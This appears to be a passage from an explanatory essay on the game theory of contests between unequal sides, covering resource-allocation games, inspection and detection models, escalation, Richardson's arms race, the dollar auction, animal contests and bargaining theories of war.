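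A game used in *David and Goliath in Old Age* (Horn, Avrahami and colleagues, 2016) shows how this works. In each round, both players divide their points among four fields. One field is then picked at random, and the player with more points there wins the round. If one player has 96 points, the other has 48, and both spread them evenly, the stronger player has 24 points on every field against the weaker player's 12 and always wins.

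The weaker player can instead leave two fields empty and put 24 points on each of the other two. It then ties wherever it competes. With 25 points on one field and 23 on the other, it would win on one field in four. But the stronger player can easily exploit a fixed plan. If it expects 24 points on two random fields, it can put 25 on three fields and 21 on the fourth. The weaker player then wins only if the randomly chosen field is the fourth and the weaker player has points there, a probability of 1/4 × 1/2, or 12.5%.

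Both players therefore have to vary what they do, as Avrahami and Kareev (2007) point out in *Distribution of Resources in a Competitive Environment*. The equilibrium is the General Lotto solution described earlier. With 48 points against 96, the weaker player leaves half of its fields empty on average and wins 25% of rounds.

Avrahami and Kareev tested the theory in an experiment with 144 participants. They concluded that both weak and strong players notice their relative strength and allocate their resources accordingly.

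Horn and colleagues repeated the test with 60 younger adults (average age 27) and 60 older adults (average age 70). Some played against opponents with equal points. The rest played 25 rounds as the weaker player and 25 as the stronger one. In theory, a player with 48 points should leave half the fields empty against an opponent with 96 but none against one with 48.

Both age groups gave up fields when they were weaker, and their allocations depended strongly on the opponent's points. Older adults were more cautious and covered more fields. Allocations changed surprisingly little from round to round, which suggests most players chose an approach early instead of learning it from defeats.

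The players got new points every round, so winning one round did not make a player stronger in the next. Repeating the evaluation would also remove most of the weaker player's advantage from sampling. If the prize goes to whoever wins more rounds, the weaker player's chance of getting it falls from 25% with one round to 16% with three and 5% with nine.

An employer may still prefer a small sample. *Optimal scrutiny in multi-period promotion tournaments* (2003) models an employer who watches workers of different skill over many periods, then promotes whoever produced more in a random sample of those periods. The employer mainly wants high total output. The best sample for this goal is always small, and it becomes a negligible fraction of the periods as their number grows. A likely reason is that a less skilled worker who expects a complete evaluation has little reason to try (the discouragement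 effect).

### What happens after detection

Suppose the weaker side repeatedly breaks the rules to try to gain one unit at a time, and an inspector checks every attempt. The detection probability, d, is the chance that one inspection catches a violation. If d is 95%, each attempt has a 5% chance of success.

If detection ends the game, the weaker side makes its first gain with probability 0.05, its second with probability 0.05², and so on. These probabilities add up to 0.05/0.95, so it can expect about 0.05 gains in total, however many attempts it plans.

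If the inspector stops 19 attempts out of 20 and detection only cancels the attempt, 100 attempts bring five gains on average, and 1,000 bring 50. A side that can keep trying without losing resources can therefore build up as much as it likes.

If detection brings a fine, the break-even rule for wins and defeats applies again, so the weaker side loses on average once the fine exceeds 1/19 of the gain from a successful attempt. The table shows how these results change when inspections are less reliable.

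| Detection probability (d) | Expected gains if detection ends the game | Expected gains from 100 attempts if detection only cancels them | Fine at which attempts break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 90 | 9 |

The expected gains before detection and the break-even fine are the same number because both equal (1 - d)/d, the odds of escaping detection.

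Exclusion can act as a fine if the weaker side also has lawful income to lose. A trader who expects ten units of lawful profit from a market would risk it for a single forbidden gain of one unit only if d were below 1/11, or about 9%.

The weaker side's expected gains also depend on whether it keeps its earlier gains after detection. If it does, it should continue until it is detected, and at d = 10% it can expect nine gains. If it instead loses all its gains when detected, a side with k gains that tries again ends up with k + 1 with probability 0.9 and with nothing otherwise. Another attempt is worthwhile only if 0.9(k + 1) is greater than k, or k is below nine, so the side does best to stop after nine gains. It gets that far with probability 0.9^9, or 39%, so it can expect about 3.5 gains.

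### Checks that miss the same things

A second inspection helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each misses 5% of violations, only 0.25% (0.05²) get past both.

But two inspectors with the same training may overlook the same things. Suppose half of all misses come from a shared blind spot, so that 2.5% of violations are invisible to every check. Each check also misses 2.5 of the remaining 97.5 percentage points, independently of the others. The probability that two checks both miss a violation is then

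0.025 + 0.975 × (0.025/0.975)² = 0.0256

That is about 2.6%, ten times the figure for independent checks. A third check of the same kind lowers it to just over 2.5%, but getting it below 2.5% requires a check that works differently, no matter how many of the same kind are added.

A blind spot is even more useful to a weaker side that can repeat a successful method. Suppose each method either always falls in the blind spot or never does, and detection cancels the attempt but has no other penalty. The weaker side can try new methods until one works and then keep using it. With two checks, a method that has worked once has a 97.5% chance of being in the blind spot. In 100 attempts, the weaker side averages about 64 gains, compared with 2.6 if it used a new method each time.

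If detection ends the game, the weaker side can't search for the blind spot, but it has a 2.5% chance of starting with a method the checks can't detect. It can then make all 100 gains, so its average is 2.5 gains. With two independent checks that each miss 5% of attempts, its average would be only 0.0025 gains. The usual calculation for repeated attempts can therefore be wrong by a factor of a thousand if the same attempt always gets the same result.

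### False alarms

More checks also create more false alarms. If each check has a 1% chance of accusing an honest side, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 checks is 1 - 0.99^100, or 63%. If an alarm ends the game, most honest sides will be eliminated before the hundredth check.

Even a single alarm can be hard to interpret. Suppose one check in 100 concerns a real violation, d is 95%, and the false alarm rate is 1%. In 10,000 checks, the inspector can expect 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so slightly more than half of the alarms are false.

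If the inspector acts only when two independent checks agree, the chance of a false alarm falls from 1% to 0.01%, but detection also falls, from 95% to 90.25%. The weaker side's expected gains before detection double to about 0.11. If three independent checks decide by majority, detection rises to 99.3% and false alarms fall to 0.03%, both better than with a single check. Repeated performance tests help the stronger side in the same way, and a shared blind spot would weaken the effect in both cases.

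### When the inspector can't check everything

So far, the inspector has checked every attempt. Inspectors usually have to choose which attempts to check, and a violator will try to act when they aren't looking. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party, the inspectee, is meeting a legal obligation it may have an interest in violating.

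Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, developed an early inspection model for the RAND Corporation. In it, the inspector can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line under a treaty that limits military production, or seismic events under a ban on nuclear tests. According to Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, the general problem extends ordinary statistical hypothesis testing by letting the inspectee choose its behaviour to make detection less likely.

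Suppose the inspector can check one of two periods, and the inspectee can violate at most once. A check always catches a violation in the same period. The inspectee sees whether the inspector has used its check. The inspector gets 1 if it catches a violation, -1 if a violation succeeds, and 0 if there is no violation. The inspectee gets the opposite. The table shows the inspector's payoffs from the choices in period one.

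| | Inspectee complies at first | Inspectee violates at once |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks period one | -1 | 1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | -1 |

If the inspector checks in period one and finds nothing, the inspectee can safely violate in period two, so the inspector gets a payoff of -1. If the inspector waits and the inspectee complies, the inspector can check in period two, and the inspectee's best choice is to comply again.

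Neither side can afford to be predictable. Let i be the probability that the inspector checks period one. Its expected payoff is -i if the inspectee complies at first, and i - (1 - i) if the inspectee violates at once. In equilibrium these must be equal, because otherwise the inspectee would always choose whichever was worse for the inspector:

-i = i - (1 - i)

The solution is i = 1/3, and the game is worth -1/3 to the inspector. A similar calculation shows that the inspectee violates in period one with probability 1/3.

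The inspectee violates successfully in four cases out of nine, is caught in one, and doesn't violate in the other four. So it succeeds four times as often as it is caught, even though a check always catches a violation in the period it covers. More checks would help the inspector more than better checks. If a check caught only 95% of violations, the game would be worth -0.345 to the inspector instead of -0.333. A second check, even at 95%, would make violation unprofitable in both periods and raise the value to zero.

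### Many periods and many violations

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves the game for any number of periods and lets the inspectee violate repeatedly. Each success adds to its gains, and it keeps them even if the inspector catches it later. Detection ends the game.

Let v(n, m, k) be the game's value to the inspector when n periods and m inspections remain and the inspectee still wants to commit up to k violations. Suppose the inspectee gains one unit from each successful violation and receives a penalty of b units if caught. The next table shows the result of each pair of choices.

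| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | v(n - 1, m - 1, k) | b |
| Inspector doesn't check | v(n - 1, m, k) | v(n - 1, m, k - 1) - 1 |

If the inspector can check every remaining period, the inspectee complies and the value is zero. If it has no inspections left, the inspectee violates in every remaining period, up to k times. All other values follow from these by working backwards, with the inspector choosing its probability at each stage so that compliance and violation are equally good for the inspectee. Writing C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m periods out of n, the solution is

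v(n, m, k) = -[C(n, m + 1) - C(n - k, m + 1)] / [C(n, 0)b^m + C(n, 1)b^(m - 1) + ... + C(n, m)]

With n = 2 and m = k = b = 1, the numerator is -1 and the denominator is 1 + 2 = 3, which again gives -1/3.

The solution is much simpler if detection ends the game without further penalty and the inspectee violates as often as it can. The inspectee's expected number of gains is then (n - m)/(m + 1). To see why, suppose the inspector chooses the m periods to inspect at random. These inspections divide the n - m uninspected periods into m + 1 gaps of equal average length. An inspectee that violates from the start gains in every period of the first gap and is caught at the first inspection.

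| Inspections in ten periods | Inspectee's expected gains, no further penalty | Net gains with a penalty of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The first few inspections reduce the inspectee's gains most. The penalty matters little when inspections are rare, because the inspectee has usually made several gains before incurring it.

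Some gains can be worth more than others. In one of von Stengel's examples, a violator repeatedly steals nuclear material, and the most valuable theft is the one that completes a bomb. Suppose a bomb takes four thefts and anything less is worthless. With three inspections in ten periods and no further penalty, the first theft would have a 70% chance of succeeding, but the chance that all four succeed would be C(6, 3)/C(10, 3), or 17%. Inspections therefore protect much better against a violator who needs to accumulate a large amount than against one who can use each gain on its own.

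The inspector usually doesn't know how much the inspectee has already stolen. In this model it doesn't need to know, because its best probability of checking depends only on the number of periods and inspections left and on the penalty factor. Von Stengel proves that this is true only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the inspectee would have gained from it. He found no intuitive explanation for the result beyond the algebra.

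### If the game continues after detection

An inspector should time its checks very differently if the game continues after detection. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes a firm that must get rid of one truckload of toxic waste a day. Each day, the firm can dispose of the load legally at a fixed cost, or dump it in a river for free and pay one unit if an inspector catches it. After being caught, it can dump again.

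Suppose there are 20 truckloads and 20 days, legal disposal costs half a unit, and the inspector can check on only one day. The inspector should then check on the first day with probability one half, which makes the expected cost of dumping half a unit, the same as legal disposal. In von Stengel's game with one check, 20 periods and no further penalty, the probability for the first period would be only 5%, because an early check gives up the threat of ending a long series of violations. Here, each catch costs the firm only one unit.

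Disposing of all 20 loads legally would cost the firm ten units. In equilibrium it expects to pay only about one unit in total, so a single check removes very little of its gain from dumping. Ferguson and Melolidakis consider von Stengel's version a better model of arms control because that game ends with the first detected violation.

### The value of announcing random inspections

In these games, the inspector benefits from catching a violation, but in arms control it may not, because a proven violation means the treaty has failed. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, allowed for payoffs in which one side's loss isn't the other's gain. He also let the inspector announce its inspection probabilities in advance. The inspectee can't do the same, because it has promised to comply and can't openly threaten to break its word.

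In a variant of the two-period game, the inspector loses half a unit and the inspectee loses one when a violation is detected. Without an announcement, the inspector still checks period one with probability 1/3. The inspectee now violates in period one with probability 2/3, because catching a violation is worth less to the inspector. Over the whole game, the inspectee violates successfully with probability 5/9 and is caught with probability 2/9, so the inspector loses 0.67 units on average.

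Now the inspector announces that it will check period one with probability 34%. If the inspectee complies at first, it can violate safely in period two whenever the inspector has already used its check, so it gains 0.34 units on average. If it violates at once, it gains 0.66 - 0.34 = 0.32 on average. It therefore complies at first, and the inspector loses only 0.34. Announcing a probability just above 1/3 can cut the inspector's loss almost in half.

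The inspector has to announce the probability but keep the actual choice secret, since an inspectee that knew the schedule would violate in the other period. The inspector must also commit to that probability, because once it expects the inspectee to comply in period one, it would rather keep its check for period two, and the inspectee knows this. Von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel or another random device whose odds the inspectee can verify.

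With more periods, the inspectee complies while any inspections remain and violates in every period after that. For ten periods, three inspections and the same penalties, the announcement reduces the inspector's expected loss from 2.1 units to 1.2, because the inspector avoids the losses from detected violations. The inspectee's expected net gain is 1.2 units with or without the announcement.

False alarms complicate such a policy. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) study inspections over time that can raise false alarms, where the inspector tells the inspectee its procedures in advance. They find that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspectee then complies. Every alarm is therefore false, but the inspector must still act on alarms because the inspectee would otherwise have no reason to keep complying.

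## Do both sides escalate?

A contest escalates when one side raises its effort and the other responds by raising its own. In a single contest for a fixed prize, inequality between the sides usually discourages escalation. We found in the first section that when the more skilled side's odds of winning are λ times the ratio of its effort to the other side's, each side spends λ/(1 + λ)² of the prize. This share equals pq, the stronger side's chance of winning times the weaker side's.

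Each side's spending therefore falls from 25% of the prize between equals to 16% at λ = 4 and 4.75% at λ = 19. Together, the two sides spend half the prize when they are equal, but less than a tenth of it when one side is almost sure to win.

Extra effort changes the odds most when the contest is close. Suppose the prize is worth 100 units and each side spends 25. If the sides are equally strong, one more unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth about as much as the unit spent. At λ = 19, it raises either side's chance by only 0.19 points, so both sides do better to cut back.

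### Which side answers a rise in effort?

When two equally skilled sides compete for a prize of 100 units and one puts in y units of effort, the other's best reply is 10√y - y. This reply rises with y until y = 25, where both sides put in the same effort, and then falls. For example, it rises from 21 to 24 when the rival's effort goes from 9 to 16, and falls from 24 to 21 when the rival's effort goes from 36 to 49.

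The side more likely to win therefore increases its effort when its rival does, while the side less likely to win reduces its effort. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, calls them the favourite and the underdog. He finds that a favourite able to commit to a level of effort in advance would choose more than in the ordinary Nash equilibrium, while an underdog able to do so would choose less.

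The table works this out for a prize of 100 units and a skill ratio of 1.5.

| Who chooses first | Effort, stronger : weaker | Weaker side's chance of winning | Average net gain, stronger : weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24 : 24 | 40% | 36 : 16 |
| Stronger side | 37.5 : 18.8 | 25% | 37.5 : 6.3 |
| Weaker side | 22.2 : 16.7 | 33% | 44.4 : 16.7 |

When the stronger side goes first, it spends more than it would if both sides chose at once, because this leads its rival to spend less. When the weaker side goes first, it spends less than it would if both chose at once, because a modest effort gives the stronger side less reason to respond. Both sides earn more when the weaker side goes first than when the stronger side does or when both choose at once, so they would agree on that order if they could choose it. The weaker side then wins less often than when both choose at once, but it saves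 more in effort than it loses in winnings.

With a skill ratio of 2 or more, a stronger side that moves first can deter its rival from competing. At λ = 4, it needs to commit only 25 units to do this, because the weaker side's first unit of effort would then return at most one unit.

*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) tested Dixit's predictions in an experiment and found partial support for them. Favourites who moved first spent more than in the equilibrium without commitment, and underdogs often chose the best reply. The subjects also used up significantly more of the prize than that equilibrium predicts. In the example above, total effort likewise rises from 48 units to 56 when the stronger side goes first.

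Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, shows that this pattern doesn't depend on the exact form of luck, provided that luck works in the same way for both sides. In this large family of contests, both sides try less hard when the underdog is made weaker. But if a different kind of luck affects one side's performance, for example because that side takes a more unusual approach with less predictable results, the favourite may no longer try harder when the underdog does.

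The weaker side sometimes tries harder than the stronger one. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, study contests with three or more players, in which strength adds to a player's output instead of making effort easier. Stronger players try harder if only the best player gets a prize, but weaker players try harder if everyone except the worst player gets the same prize, since they are the ones in danger of coming last. With two players, these two prize rules are the same, and earlier work found that both players choose the same effort whatever their strengths.

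### When the winner inherits the advantage

All these results assume a fixed prize. But a government that survives a rebellion also keeps the army and the police, which will help it against the next one. Mehlum and Moene (2005), in *Fighting against the odds*, included this advantage in a model of repeated contests and reached the opposite conclusion about inequality.

In each round, an incumbent and a challenger fight for power. The winner collects a fixed income, say 100 units, and starts the next round as the incumbent. The two groups are identical except that the incumbent can field a fighting force more cheaply. This advantage works like a skill ratio of λ in the incumbent's favour, so it wins with probability p = λ/(1 + λ).

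Let F be the full value of winning a round, including the better starting position in the next. By the result for single contests, each side spends p(1 - p)F. After subtracting this, the incumbent expects to gain

pF - p(1 - p)F = p²F

from the round and the challenger expects (1 - p)²F, on top of what each would have as the next round's challenger. Being the incumbent is therefore worth p²F - (1 - p)²F more, which simplifies to (2p - 1)F. This advantage arrives one round later, so each side multiplies it by a discount factor δ, the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one:

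F = 100 + δ(2p - 1)F, and so F = 100 / (1 - δ(2p - 1))

A larger advantage makes the contest less close, which reduces the fraction of F that each side spends, but it also makes winning more valuable. With δ = 0.8, raising the incumbent's chance of winning from 50% to 55% reduces the fraction only from 25% to 24.75%, while F rises from 100 units to 109. Each side therefore spends 26.9 units instead of 25.

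| Incumbent's advantage (λ) | Incumbent's chance of winning | Value of winning (F) | Each side spends | Each side spends if the advantage can't change hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 75% | 167 | 31 | 19 |
| 9 | 90% | 278 | 25 | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 357 | 17 | 4.75 |
| 99 | 99% | 463 | 4.6 | 1 |

With δ = 0.8, spending is highest at an advantage of λ = 3. Any advantage between 1 and 9 leads to more spending than equality does, and only a larger advantage leads to less.

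Spending also understates the fighting, because the incumbent gets more force for its money. Each side spends 25 units both at λ = 1 and at λ = 9. If the two sides' costs per unit of force average 1 in both cases, they field 50 units of force between them at λ = 1. At λ = 9, the incumbent pays 0.2 per unit and the challenger 1.8, so together they field 139. Mehlum and Moene prove that widening the gap between the two costs while keeping their average the same always increases the total force.

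Unequal strength intensifies fighting when the advantage comes with a position that either side can win. The last column of the table shows that this assumption reverses the usual result. If the advantage belongs permanently to one group, winning a round doesn't change the next one. The prize is then just the 100 units, and inequality reduces fighting as before.

In *The battle of regimes* (2011), Mehlum and Moene show that when neither group has an incumbency advantage, giving a small one to either group alone makes winning more valuable to both. This is because the favoured group then has more to gain from power and its rival has more to lose from being out of power.

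Mehlum and Moene (2016) find in *Unequal power and the dynamics of rivalry* that fighting in a single round is fiercest when a strong incumbent faces a challenger that would be impossible to remove once it had won. We used their equations to calculate an example with δ = 0.8 and an incumbent that gets about five times as much force as the challenger from each unit it spends. Winning is worth about 368 units to the challenger, which would then collect 100 units a round forever. It is worth only about 164 to the incumbent, which would have to defend itself again. The challenger spends 77 units a round and the incumbent 35, but the challenger wins only 30% of the time. Together they spend more than the 100 units that power brings in that round.

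Their example is South Africa under apartheid, where a powerful government faced a movement that both sides expected to hold power permanently if it ever won. The same mechanism can hurt a weaker side. If it has a good prospect of growing strong in power, the incumbent resists harder now, and a weak enough challenger would be better off without that prospect. (A related fear of a rival's future strength is behind preventive war.)

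High stakes can also make a settlement impossible. Suppose either side could break a peace agreement with a surprise attack that made it the incumbent. Each side would then keep the peace only if its share were worth at least what an incumbent expects from fighting on. With δ = 0.8, a lasting peace would be worth 500 units in total. At λ = 9, an incumbent expects 236 units from fighting on, so there is enough for both sides. At λ = 19, it expects 326, and no division of the 500 units satisfies both.

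Mehlum and Moene cite as evidence civil wars in which rebels fought for years with little chance of success, such as UNITA in Angola between 1975 and 2000. They also cite James Fearon's estimate that 128 civil wars between 1945 and 1999 lasted 11.1 years on average. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because rebels may also fight on to avoid prison or death, or because they live off smuggling. In Fearon's figures, wars over valuable contraband were especially long.

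### Richardson's arms race

The sides in these models calculate what effort is worth to them. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who also pioneered numerical weather forecasting, described an arms race between two countries that simply react to each other. If x and y are their levels of arms, then

rate of change of x = k₁y - a₁x + g₁

rate of change of y = k₂x - a₂y + g₂

The reaction coefficients k₁ and k₂ measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The restraint coefficients a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly the burden of each country's own arms discourages it from adding more. The constants g₁ and g₂ stand for grievances, which lead a country to arm even against an unarmed rival.

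Arms stop changing when both rates are zero. To see whether they return to that point after a disturbance, suppose that x is off by u and y by v, and that both gaps grow at the same rate s. The grievances cancel out, leaving

(s + a₁)u = k₁v and (s + a₂)v = k₂u

Multiplying the two equations together eliminates u and v:

(s + a₁)(s + a₂) = k₁k₂

The left side of the equation equals a₁a₂ at s = 0 and increases as s rises above 0. If a₁a₂ is less than k₁k₂, the equation has a positive solution for s, and the gaps grow. If a₁a₂ is greater than k₁k₂, every solution is negative, and the gaps shrink. The race is therefore stable only if the product of the restraint coefficients exceeds the product of the reaction coefficients.

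Suppose both countries have restraint 1, grievance 1 and reaction 0.9. If both have the same level of arms, x, that level stops changing when 0.9x - x + 1 = 0, so each country settles at 10. With reaction 1.1, each country's arms grow by 0.1x + 1 per year, without limit. The two races are similar at first. Starting from zero, each country has 0.95 units after one year in the stable race and 1.05 in the unstable one. After ten years the figures are 6.3 and 17, and after fifty they are 9.9 and about 1,470.

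The race stops if the product of the two countries' restraints exceeds the product of their reactions, so one country's poverty can stop a race that both would otherwise continue. Suppose reaction stays at 1.1 on both sides, but the poorer country has a restraint of 1.5 because it feels the burden more. The product of the restraints is then 1.5, which exceeds the reactions' product of 1.21, and arms settle at about 9 units for the richer country and 7.2 for the poorer one. If the two countries fought with these arms under the ratio form, with γ = 1 and equal skill, the poorer country would win 45% of the time.

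The outcome can also depend on how many arms the countries start with. Suppose reaction is 1.1, restraint is 1, and each country has a goodwill of 1 instead of a grievance, so g₁ and g₂ are both -1. When both countries have x units of arms, each country's arms change by 0.1x - 1 per year. They disarm completely if both start with 9 units, but their arms grow without limit if both start with 11.

In the model, neither country considers what its arms are for or whether its next increase will provoke another. Richardson said the equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. A country that did think might notice that, under the ratio form, ten units against ten give it the same chance of winning as one against one. It would also stop arming well before the cost exceeded anything it could win, so unlimited growth could describe only one phase of an arms race.

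The evidence that each side escalates in response to the other is mixed at best. Richardson compared the military budgets of France and Russia with those of Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913, and found that the yearly increase in their combined spending rose almost in a straight line with the total. But five years of budgets give only four increases, and two alliances that armed for separate reasons could have produced a similar line. For the Cold War, researchers have often found that a country's own budget in the previous year predicts its military spending better than its rival's arms do. This suggests that habit and domestic politics influence spending at least as much as reaction to the rival does.

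### The dollar auction

Even people who stop to think can escalate if they can't recover what they have spent. The economist Martin Shubik illustrated this in 1971 with a game in which an auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid.

Suppose bids rise by five cents and two bidders have reached 95 and 90 cents. If the lower bidder quits, it loses 90 cents. If it bids a dollar and wins, it breaks even. Its rival then loses 95 cents if it quits, but only five cents if it bids $1.05 and wins. Once both have bid at least a dollar, the lower bidder still loses less by raising its bid and winning than by quitting.

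The lower bidder must pay what it has already bid whether or not it quits. Raising its bid always commits another ten cents for a chance at 100. That is worthwhile whenever it thinks its rival is more than 10% likely to quit, however high the bids already are.

If both bidders reason this way, there is an equilibrium in which each quits with probability 10% whenever it is behind, much as in the war of attrition described earlier. Together they pay 95 cents on average, but they pay more than a dollar in about 35% of auctions and three dollars or more in only about 4%. Shubik reported that totals between three and five dollars were not uncommon, so real bidders seem to continue for longer than this calculation predicts. Some may want to justify their earlier bids, or refuse to let the other bidder win. A poorer bidder may also run out of money first, and then it pays everything it has bid and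 gets nothing.

Overspending also occurs in experiments where everyone chooses an effort once per round. In the study by Baik and colleagues, students with a medium budget spent 70 tokens on average, although the equilibrium was 40. A group of three therefore spent about 210 tokens competing for a prize of 180. An effort of 70 would be the equilibrium if winning were worth 315 tokens, so perhaps the students valued winning itself.

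Even slight overspending can turn a weaker side's average gain into a loss. In the contest for 100 units with a skill ratio of 19, the weaker side gains only a quarter of a unit on average. If both sides spend 15% more than in equilibrium, as students with small budgets did in Baik and colleagues' experiment, the odds don't change, but the weaker side loses about half a unit per contest on average, while the stronger side still gains almost 90.

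### Do closely matched rivals fight longer?

Animals also compete for territory, food and mates, and biologists have studied how they decide when to stop. Most of these contests involve little injury. In *What Determines the Duration of War*, Briffa (2014) describes two ways a losing animal might decide to withdraw and asks which fits wars between states.

In mutual assessment, each animal compares its rival's strength with its own. In the sequential assessment model, each exchange of displays or blows acts as a statistical sample, giving a noisy reading of the difference in strength. The error in the average reading shrinks with the square root of the number of exchanges, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many exchanges. Closely matched rivals should therefore fight longer. A much weaker animal quickly learns that it is weaker and leaves before the fight has done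 it much harm.

With self-assessment, an animal ignores its rival's strength and fights until it reaches the limit of what it can bear. A stronger animal can bear more, so it usually lasts longer.

Longer contests between close rivals do not by themselves show mutual assessment, because they can also occur without it. Suppose each animal knows nothing about its rival, has a strength from 1 to 10, and can fight for that many minutes. A contest ends when the weaker animal is exhausted, so its length in minutes equals the loser's strength. If the two strengths differ by one, the loser can have any strength from 1 to 9, and the average contest lasts five minutes. If they differ by eight, the loser has a strength of 1 or 2, and the average is a minute and a half.

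A better test is to consider the winner's strength and the loser's strength separately. Under mutual assessment, contests should be shorter when the winner is stronger, because the loser sees sooner that it can't win. Under self-assessment, contests should last longer when the loser is stronger. They should also last somewhat longer when the winner is stronger, because stronger winners beat stronger rivals on average. In the example, an animal of strength 10 beats rivals with an average strength of 5, while one of strength 4 beats rivals with an average of 2, so the stronger winner has longer fights.

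The test can rule out mutual assessment but can't confirm it. If contests last longer when the winner is stronger, the loser isn't using mutual assessment. If they are shorter, the loser may be using it, but a strong winner could also be inflicting damage that brings the loser to its limit sooner.

Briffa applied the test to 44 wars between pairs of states, using the Correlates of War data for 1823 to 2003. He left out wars between coalitions and wars without a clear winner. He measured each state's power in five ways: energy consumption, military personnel, total population, urban population and a combined index. Wars lasted longer when the loser was more powerful, and also when the winner was more powerful. He found no support for the idea that fighting goes on until the weaker side learns that it is weaker, and concluded that attrition decides when wars end.

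The duration of the wars was as closely related to the winner's power as to the loser's, whereas in most animal contests the loser's strength matters more. One possible reason is that powerful states fight over larger areas and at greater distances, which would lengthen a war whichever side was losing.

The result applies to the resources states had when they entered the war, and they may have committed very different shares of them. There is also a selection problem, because two governments that can easily tell which of them is stronger may settle their dispute without fighting, and a data set of wars omits such disputes. Mutual assessment could therefore prevent many wars between unequal states even if the length of the wars that do occur shows no sign of it.

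## When does an unequal balance last without war?

War destroys some of what two sides are fighting over, so both can gain by dividing it peacefully. Suppose they dispute 100 units, the stronger side would win a war with probability 90%, and war would destroy 20 units, leaving 80 for the winner. If they fight, the stronger side expects 0.9 × 80 = 72 units and the weaker side expects 0.1 × 80 = 8. Both therefore prefer to war any division that gives the stronger side more than 72 units and less than 92.

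Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that no outside authority has to enforce such a division, because either side can still fight if the other breaks it. Risk aversion widens the range of divisions both sides would accept. If each side values its holdings at their square root, the stronger side would accept anything above 65 units and the weaker side anything above 0.8.

Both sides still arm in peace because their arms determine the terms of the settlement. In the earlier common-pool contest between sides with 200 and 100 units at γ = 1, each spends 75 units on arms and expects an income of 60 if war destroys 20% of the pool. If they divide the pool peacefully in proportion to their chances of winning, each receives 75 but still spends 75 on arms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that both sides arm less if each receives what it would expect from war plus half of what peace saves. Each then spends 67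 units on arms and receives 83.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why wars happen when a bargain is available. One answer is that the sides disagree about the odds. In the first example, if the weaker side thinks it has more than a 35% chance of winning, it will demand more than 28 units, but the stronger side won't accept less than 72. Telling each other the truth may not help, because each side gains by appearing stronger than it is.

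In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that explanations based on incomplete information often account poorly for long wars. He argues that war can occur even when both sides know the odds, if those odds are about to change.

### When the weaker side is about to grow stronger

Suppose output is 100 units in every period, and each period counts 90% as much as the one before. All output from now on is then worth 1,000 units. War would permanently destroy 20% of it, so the winner would get 800. The stronger side now has a 90% chance of winning, so it can expect 720 units from attacking.

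Suppose the weaker side's chance of winning will jump from 10% to 50% in the next period. From then on it could expect 400 units by fighting, so it would accept no less in a bargain. That leaves at most 600 for the stronger side, worth 540 today. Even if the weaker side hands over all 100 units of current output, the stronger side gets a total worth only 640 today, so it does better by attacking now.

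Both sides would prefer a binding agreement that gave the declining side 75 units in every period, which would be worth 750 to it and 250 to the rising side. But the rising side can't bind itself to this agreement. One period later, it could expect 400 units from fighting, so it would demand better terms. This is called a commitment problem, and an attack to prevent a rival from growing stronger is called a preventive war.

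Powell's condition for such a war can be written as

D + δW > V

where D is what the declining side can expect by fighting now, W is what the rising side will be able to expect by fighting next period, δ is the weight on the next period, and V is the value of all output. In the example, 720 + 0.9 × 400 = 1,080, which is more than 1,000. Put another way, the rising side's prospects in war improve by more than the war would destroy.

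No peaceful deal is possible if the weaker side's chance of winning will rise above 39%. Below that, whether a deal is possible depends on how the two sides will divide the later gains from peace. If the rising side will take all of those gains, even a rise to 14% is enough to cause war.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the weaker side's chance of winning rises from 10% to 50% in four equal steps, it can give its rival all output for four periods. The rival would then get up to 738 units in total, slightly more than it expects from war. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power also underlie two other causes of war, first-strike advantages and disputes over things that affect future strength, such as territory.

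In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why the rising side doesn't limit its own future power. States sometimes do this by abandoning an arms programme or creating a demilitarised zone. In the example, the rising side could make a deal possible by limiting its future chance of winning to 38%. However, its rival would need to be able to verify the limit, which is the problem in the inspection games discussed earlier.

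*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, summarises a further objection by Debs and Monteiro. If everyone can see a military build-up before it makes a side stronger, the threat of attack should deter that side from starting it. A preventive war over arms therefore requires uncertainty about whether the balance of power will shift. This argument applies to investments a side chooses to make, and it's less convincing when a country grows stronger because its population or economy is growing.

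### The long-run reward of victory

War can also be worthwhile when the odds of winning stay the same, because a victory that eliminates the rival ends the need to arm against it. Suppose that in peace the two sides divide 100 units of output per period according to their chances of winning, and each uses its own resources to arm. War would destroy 20% of this period's output but no later output.

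The stronger side, with a 90% chance of winning, gets 90 units this period in peace and expects 72 in war, which is 18 fewer. From the next period on, it expects 90 units per period before spending on arms, whether it has a sure share in peace or a 90% chance of having everything after a war. But in peace it must keep spending on arms. The stronger side therefore gains from war if its discounted saving on future arms exceeds 18% of one period's output.

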